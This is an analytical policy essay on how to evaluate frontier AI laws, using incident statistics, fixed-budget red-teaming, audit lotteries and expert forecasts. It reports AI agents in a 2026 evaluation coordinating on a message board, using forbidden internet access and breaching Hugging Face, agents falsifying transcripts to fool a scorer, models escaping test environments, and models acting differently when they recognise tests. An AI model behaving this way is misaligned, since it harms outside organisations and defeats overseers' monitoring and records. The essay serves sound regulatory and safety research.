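Paying outsiders to break a safeguard is the most direct way to test it. The results are comparable from year to year only if the attackers have the same resources each time, for example five skilled people for 100 hours. Suppose such teams succeed in 12 of 20 attempts one year and four of 20 the next. If the second year's teams had half as much time, nobody could tell whether the safeguards had improved or the attackers had run out of time.

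Attackers' tools also improve, so testers could run each exercise twice, once with the tools of the first year and once with current ones. The first run would show whether the developer's defences have improved, and the second would show whether someone could get in today, which matters more to the public. Testers should draw the attacks from a secret pool so that developers cannot prepare for particular ones.

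The test setting also has to stay the same from year to year. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the cyber evaluation, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A developer that reported results for the bare model one year and the product the next would appear to have made a large improvement even if neither had changed.

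System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain many test results, but the results don't form a consistent series because developers choose their own tests and change them over time. The reports that SB 53 requires may not be any more consistent because, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law sets no particular standards for them.

### When a model recognises the test

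Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a fixed budget doesn't correct for that. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2.8% of them. Its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, so the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer can report that misbehaviour has almost halved, even though the rate in real use is still 10%.

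Test results may not reflect how an AI system behaves in ordinary use, just as window dressing can make a bank's reported figures unrepresentative. As with banks, the remedy is to check ordinary activity too. An outside body could compare a random sample of records from ordinary use with test results on the same kind of task. If the gap between the two grows, regulators should give the tests less weight.

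The agents in the Hugging Face case knew they were working on a benchmark and put a lot of effort into guessing how it would be scored. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the record. METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it saw were small experiments. The true share is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed several cases.

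AI agents may be able to edit the logs used to oversee their developers. Bank supervisors don't have this problem, since a derivative cannot edit the bank's accounts. Developers need to keep their logs where agents can't reach them, and auditors need to check that they do. Otherwise, every indicator that relies on those logs is in doubt.

### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity inside its network, and on 20 July it warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

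Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue.

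These events were near misses, which could have led to harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. But someone has to recognise them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

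Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The public first heard of one attack from its victim and of the other breaches from the developer. Either party can disclose an attack on an outside company, but if agents misuse only the developer's own systems, the developer may be the only one able to notice. The known cases of 2026 are therefore probably an incomplete baseline.

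They may also make later years look better than they are. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. A fall in incidents over the following months could be due to the shutdown of the riskiest model rather than to the law.

### What regulators receive

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for a reporting system on the grounds that even perfectly designed rules would not prevent every serious harm. California now has one, but outsiders can learn little from it so far. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially, and the portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number of reports. The law requires the state to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission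 request documents and information from providers of designated models, but the answers go only to officials.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Under the legal definition, as National Law Review summarises it, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable on that ground. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

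Reporting deadlines leave another gap because they run from discovery, not from the event. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which had begun to compromise Hugging Face's systems nine days earlier. A 72-hour deadline would have started only when OpenAI had reason to believe an incident had occurred. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen. Regulators should record both the time from the event to its discovery and the time from discovery to the report.

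### More reports, fewer incidents

Better monitoring can make a successful regime look like a failure. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year and detect 30% of them, so a regulator receives 30 reports. Oversight then cuts the number of incidents to 50 and raises detection to 80%. The regulator now receives 40 reports, a third more than before, although incidents have halved. Reports can also fall without any improvement in safety. If the number of incidents stays at 100 but detection drops to 15%, the regulator receives only 15 reports.

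A regulator that knows the detection rate can estimate the true number of incidents by dividing the number reported by that rate. An outside team could estimate the rate by staging harmless incidents without telling the staff who monitor the systems. If the staff notice 24 of 80, the detection rate is about 30%. If the staged incidents are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated rate will be too high and the estimated number of incidents too low.

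Regulators should count each incident in the period when it happened, even if it is discovered later. OpenAI has used improved methods to search the records of millions of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour. If such a search found ten cases from the previous spring, counting them by date of discovery would make the developer's record appear to worsen suddenly, just after it had started to search more thoroughly.

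Incident counts are also a weak basis for comparing companies. If one developer reports 20 incidents and another reports five, the first may only have a better reporting system. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal incident response plans, but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Fining developers for each incident they report would discourage reporting, so it makes more sense to penalise concealment and delay.

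### Incidents per hour of work

Other industries express accident risk per unit of activity. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry states the public's risk of death per plant-year. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the agent-hour, one agent working for one hour. Incidents during training could be divided by the number of training runs.

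Suppose incidents rise from 50 to 100 a year while agent-hours rise from 10 million to 40 million. The rate falls from 5 to 2.5 incidents per million agent-hours, so agents have become safer to run even though total incidents have doubled. A regulator should publish both the rate, which is the better measure of a developer's conduct, and the total, which is a closer measure of the threat to the public.

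No regulator appears to publish such a denominator yet. METR gives a rough one for a single incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If there were 40,000 agents, 3% used the board and just under 2% joined the attack.

These percentages don't predict the next evaluation well. The 700 agents coordinated through the board, so their decisions were not independent. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and an evaluation without such tasks might have had no attack.

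Agent-hours would not be hard to collect, since the transcripts record roughly when each agent started and stopped. But a developer could lower its rate by running millions of agents on harmless spreadsheet work. A regulator can prevent this by separately counting the hours when agents had internet access, held credentials or worked on cyberattacks. Agents will also do more in an hour as they get faster, so the number of actions they take would be a useful second measure.

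### Two incomplete lists

A regulator can estimate how many incidents everyone has missed by comparing two lists. Biologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If the lists are independent and every incident has the same chance of appearing on a given list:

*estimated total = (incidents on the first list × incidents on the second) ÷ incidents on both*

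Suppose a developer lists 30 incidents, an outside body lists 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The outside body found 12 of the developer's 30, which suggests it finds 40% of all incidents. If its 20 are 40% of the total, there were 50 incidents. The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, so both missed about 12. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to about 60, even if chance is the only source of error.

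METR ran a related check on its own data. It picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for each one in the transcripts of the agents' work. The share it found is an estimate of how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

The formula underestimates the total when the same incidents are easy for both sides to find. Suppose there were 125 incidents, 25 conspicuous and 100 obscure. The developer finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the obscure ones, 30 in all. The outside body finds 60% and 5%, 20 in all. On average, 12 or 13 incidents will appear on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous, and the formula will give a total of about 48. That is less than half the true number, even though neither side copied from the other. If the outside body learned of some incidents from the developer's own announcements, the estimate would be lower still.

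When researchers estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists, the estimate will be too high if the lists cover different kinds of incident. For example, a developer's monitors may mostly catch incidents on its own network, while an outside body that collects complaints from victims hears mostly about attacks elsewhere, so few incidents appear on both lists. However, conspicuous incidents probably dominate most lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so an estimate from two lists is usually safer to read as a minimum. A third list, perhaps from cloud companies, would help researchers detect some of these patterns.

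Someone also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face did so because they had found the same stolen credentials. If researchers overlooked four of the 12 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 50 to 75. Anonymised yearly totals don't contain the details needed for matching, so officials with access to the confidential reports would have to match them themselves or let researchers see the reports under secrecy rules.

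## Study designs that could isolate the effect of designating AI developers

Even complete incident records would not show how many incidents a law had prevented. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group the law does not cover, and frontier AI laws leave them little to choose from. The FRONTIER Act focuses only on a handful of companies, said Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of these companies offer their models in California, New York and the EU, so several laws apply to each of them at once. They also replace their models every few months. If incidents fall in the year after a law takes effect, the cause could be that law, another law or a safer model.

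### How much a few companies can show

Suppose a law covers five developers, and none of them causes a catastrophe in three years. That makes 15 firm-years without one. If catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate, the highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is:

*highest plausible rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ firm-years = 3.0 ÷ 15 = 0.2 per firm per year*

If five developers go three years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the catastrophe rate is still about 0.2 per firm per year, which is an average of one catastrophe a year across the five. Those three years therefore rule out only a level of risk that nobody would tolerate anyway. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per firm per year would take 60 years without a catastrophe at any of the five.

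Smaller incidents are more common, but a few of them still prove little. Suppose developers have ten incidents in the year before a law and five in the year after, with the same number of agent-hours in both. If the law had no effect, each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to five is then:

*p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 + 3,003) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 9,888 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.30*

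Each number in brackets is the number of ways that a given count of the 15 incidents, from zero to five, can fall in one particular year. If the law had no effect, a result this uneven would still occur about three times in ten.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *r* is the incident rate after the law divided by the rate before it, and activity stays the same, they need approximately:

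*expected incidents before = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True fall in the rate | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 25% | 221 | 166 |

Real studies would need more incidents than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that incidents are independent, and if each flaw typically causes three at a time, the required numbers triple. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes. Adding a group the law doesn't cover, to account for those changes, raises the number of pre-law incidents needed to detect a halving from 49 to about 82 in each group, assuming the uncovered group starts with as many incidents and its numbers stay the same.

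A broad definition of an incident helps by giving researchers more events to count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident do not require harm. For example, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if nobody misuses them.

Testers can also create their own events by trying to break safeguards with a fixed budget. To detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 30%, they would need about 40 attempts before the law and 40 after it. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there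 were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. If GAO repeated the test every year with more trials and the same methods, it would have a series of results that began before any federal law.

But even a thousand attacks on each developer would show only that five companies had improved. The designs below are meant to identify why.

### Models on either side of a line

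Cappelletti and colleagues could compare banks just above and below a designation threshold because the euro area had more than 110 designated banks. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold may have no more than two developers near it.

There are more models than developers, so a researcher could compare models trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations with models trained with slightly less. If the two groups would have been equally risky without the law, a jump in attackers' success rate at the threshold measures the effect of the extra duties. But developers know the threshold and can plan training runs to stop at 9×10²⁵. An unusual number of models just below the threshold would suggest they had done so. To allow this comparison, a law must also require developers to report compute and test results for models somewhat below the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act does not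 do.

Raising a threshold would provide another comparison, much like the release of US banks in 2018. Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication. Researchers could use those six months to measure the developers about to leave, then compare them with developers that remain covered. However, the bill directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that exclude developers whose activities present no catastrophic risk. The released developers would probably be the safest to begin with, and their risks might have developed differently from the others' even if the threshold had not changed.

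### Laws that start on different dates

California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement follows in 2028. When states adopt a policy at different times, researchers can often compare the early states with the late ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called states "laboratories of democracy" at a December event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Comparing states is harder for frontier AI because their laws apply to the same few companies, and a developer that trains one model for the whole country can't make the training safer only in California.

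Researchers can still check whether each duty, when it takes effect, changes the outcome it is meant to change. From January 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline should shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but it has no obvious effect on how long developers take to fix a flaw. If reporting suddenly speeds up that month and fixes do not, the deadline is a likely cause, provided nothing else made reporting faster at that time. The deadline's effect would be harder to isolate if developers prepared early or a second law took effect on the same date. This approach also requires the states to keep dated records in a common format and the later laws to remain in force.

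If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Illinois's audits might never begin. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan's rewritten version, which would leave stricter state laws in place, existed only as an outline in late November.

The federal bill's timetable might be more useful to researchers than the states' dates. Under the July text, the government must open its incident reporting system within 180 days of enactment, while safety frameworks and compliance audits are due after a year. Researchers would then have about six months of incident reports from before the first audits were due. They would need 49 incidents in that period to detect a halving, so developers would have to report nearly 100 a year. Reporting would also be new to many developers, so part of any change in the count would come from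 better detection.

Companies that later grow into a higher tier would have 90 days to comply. Researchers could compare them with companies that had not yet reached that tier, if the two groups' risks had been moving in parallel. But companies enter a tier because their revenue or spending has risen, and fast growth may change their risks regardless of the law.

### Covered and uncovered models at one company

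Comparing models within a single company controls for differences in management and staff between companies. The EU's AI Act allows this comparison because it attaches duties to particular models, and a developer may have one model above the EU's compute threshold and another below it. A researcher would track the safeguards on both models and assume that the two sets of safeguards would have improved equally without the law.

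Shared safeguards would cause the study to underestimate the law's effect. Suppose attackers initially succeed in 60% of attempts against either model. The law leads the company to build a better filter for the covered model, which lowers the attackers' success rate to 30%. The company also puts a simpler version of the filter on the uncovered model, which lowers the rate there to 45%. If both rates would have stayed at 60% without the law, the law lowered the covered model's rate by 30 percentage points, but comparing the two models gives an estimate of only 15 points.

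The study can also overstate the effect. If the company moves its safety staff from the uncovered model to the covered one, attackers might succeed in 70% of attempts against the uncovered model. The study would then report an effect of 40 points. Records of which staff and filters served each model would help researchers judge the direction of the error. The law would have to require test results and incident reports for uncovered models too, at least from companies that are already covered. Even then, the design can't measure the effect of duties that protect the whole company, such as securing its network better.

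### Audits by lottery

A lottery is the surest way to keep extra oversight unrelated to risk. The law could require the same minimum audit of every designated developer, with a lottery to decide which ones also get a deeper audit, or which get it first.

The FRONTIER Act might create an opportunity for a randomized study. Very large developers would have to engage an IVO within a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If only one or two IVOs existed by then, developers would have to queue, and a lottery would be a fair way to decide the order.

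With so few companies, however, even a lottery may prove little. If three of six developers get deep audits, there are 20 possible draws. If those three turn out to be the safest, a test that allows for effects in either direction gives a p-value of 0.10. That is the lowest value possible, so no result could be significant at the usual 5% level. With eight developers and four deep audits, there are 70 possible draws, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. Redrawing every six months would add possibilities, but a flaw fixed after a spring audit would stay fixed in the autumn, when the company might be in the group without deep audits.

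A better design would randomly choose which systems inside each company are closely examined. Suppose an auditor lists 40 systems at a developer, including its test environments, its log storage and the controls on access to model weights. The auditor draws 20 of them for close examination, and outside attackers later try to break into all 40. If they succeed with five of the closely examined systems and 13 of the others, the p-value is about 0.025. The design requires that the developer not learn the draw in advance and that examining one system not change how well the company protects the others. A security team that learns from the audit will probably fix similar flaws elsewhere, so the study would tend to understate the benefit.

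The Under Secretary could try to use the House bill's extra assessments for such a lottery. But the bill doesn't mention random selection, and a developer might object that a lottery does not establish that an assessment is necessary. A clause explicitly allowing random selection would avoid that objection. The results would show what deeper audits add at companies the law already covers, much as the studies of supervisory hours did for banks. They would not show the effect of designation as a whole.

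### A second assessor who hasn't seen the result

Many studies would depend on test results that developers produce themselves. A second assessor can check these results by repeating a random sample of the tests without knowing what the developer found. Suppose a developer reports that attackers succeed in 5% of attempts, while the second assessor finds 15%. A year later, the figures are 4% and 5%. The developer's figures show hardly any progress, but the second assessor's show that the attackers' success rate has fallen by two-thirds and that the developer's reports have become much more accurate.

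This design measures whether the reported figures are reliable. It can also show whether they become more reliable after designation, if the second assessments begin before the duties take effect. Both assessors need the same version of the model, the same time and tools, and similar skill, or the gap between their results will reflect those differences. The two assessors can also agree and both be wrong, for example because the model recognises the test.

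The FRONTIER Act allows extra assessments to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", among other purposes. But it does not require that a different IVO do the work, or that the second IVO do it without seeing the first result. The law should require both.

A government agency could be the second assessor. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a covered model before release. Developers would also have to hand over information about their own safety tests, which the agency would have to keep from the staff repeating those tests.

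### Forecasts before and after

Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, even though testing can't count catastrophes. Before a law takes effect, organisers could ask a panel of experts for the chance of a precisely defined event within two years, and repeat the question later. Half the panel, chosen at random, would assume that the law applies, and the other half would assume that it does not. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the panel's estimate of the law's effect.

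Splitting the panel matters because news can change forecasts more than any law does. Experts questioned in June 2026 and again in August would probably have raised their estimates after the attack on Hugging Face, so a comparison of the two rounds would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of a law. Comparing the two halves of the panel within a single round avoids this problem, because both have seen the same news.

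The wording of the question can also mislead. Legislatures often act after a scare, so an expert might think a catastrophe more likely if Congress passes a bill than if it doesn't, even if the bill would reduce the risk. Organisers can avoid this by asking the experts to imagine that the bill passes or fails by a single vote.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement. Organisers can score them on questions with early answers, such as whether regulators will receive more than a given number of incident reports next year. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. But someone who predicts ordinary incidents well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

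Forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of a law's effect than the other designs could provide, but only forecasts address catastrophes directly. They also record what people expected before they knew the results, which makes it harder to call every outcome a success afterwards. The law would have to fund the panel and require organisers to publish the questions and answers before the duties begin.

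### What to write into the law

Most of these studies are impossible if planning starts only after the law has been in force for three years. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Evaluators need such records as much as auditors do.

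| To fix in advance | Example of a clause | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Incident counts, agent-hours and fixed-budget attacks from before the duties begin, for covered and uncovered models | Perhaps six months of incident reports before the first audits, none required for models below the compute line |
| Evaluator | A named body outside the enforcing agency, with a right to confidential records | GAO, but only for the market in IVOs |
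| Criteria | Success if attackers using the first year's tools succeed half as often after two years, failure if their success rate has not fallen | None |
| Review date | Two years after the first deep audits | Reviews of thresholds and framework rules, but not of the law's effect |

Under the bill, GAO's yearly report on the supply of IVOs would also cover barriers to entry and how independent IVOs are of the AI industry. Independence matters because auditors beholden to the industry would make any study that relies on their audits unreliable. But GAO could find the market competitive and the IVOs independent every year while developers became no safer. Congress could largely fix this by also asking GAO to estimate how the assessments affect developers' conduct and the risk to the public. GAO asked FSOC to plan this kind of evaluation in 2012.

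The Under Secretary's yearly incident reports, due from 2028, would contain anonymised totals that researchers could not match to particular companies or to the dates their duties began. The bill would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to unredacted assessments, but would exempt the government's copies from freedom of information requests. Developers and IVOs would have to keep the supporting material for only five years, so an evaluator who started in the seventh year might find the earliest records gone.

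Another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board at the federal cybersecurity agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no power to regulate and would publish its criteria for selecting cases. Because it would be separate from enforcement, it would be a more neutral evaluator than the Under Secretary. But a board that studies only failures can't tell how often oversight prevents them, so it would need a broader mandate.

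The office also needs funding, because without enough staff to check what developers send, it will collect a poor baseline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two sponsors. That draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, which finds no comparable provisions in the later FRONTIER Act.

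The criteria should include a category for inconclusive results, besides pass and fail, because many results will be inconclusive with so few companies. The law should specify what follows from each outcome. A failing grade shouldn't lead automatically to repeal, because if auditors find flaws and developers ignore them, the remedy is better enforcement.

A review can also come too late. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a proposed three-year ban on new state rules by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." After two years, an evaluator could judge whether developers fix flaws faster and resist attacks better, but not whether catastrophes have become rarer.

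### Acting before there is proof

Legislators have a strong reason not to wait for proof. If five developers need 60 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is low, the first clear evidence that oversight was needed may be a catastrophe. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's tests, said that someone will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack if Congress does not act.

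A simple calculation supports her. A law that costs $200 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. None of the studies described here could detect an effect that small, so the decision to start has to rest on judgement.

But the same calculation would make a useless $200 million law look just as attractive, and legislators can't use it to decide which duties to keep. An ineffective law also does harm if it reassures the public, occupies the few qualified auditors or replaces a stronger state law. Evaluators can detect these problems while the law is in force, so the need for evaluation is no reason to delay it. All the designated companies can start on the same day, with the lottery deciding only which of them get more than the minimum oversight.

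Opponents of state rules don't have proof either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Evaluation can still conflict with safety. Spending a year collecting a baseline delays the new duties by a year, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close. Legislators could instead require records immediately and the other duties a few months later, and accept a weaker study. If auditors believe that a developer is near a catastrophe, they should examine it at once, even if the lottery didn't select it for close auditing. The evaluator should still count that developer in its original group, because moving the riskiest developers into the closely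 audited group would make the audits look harmful.
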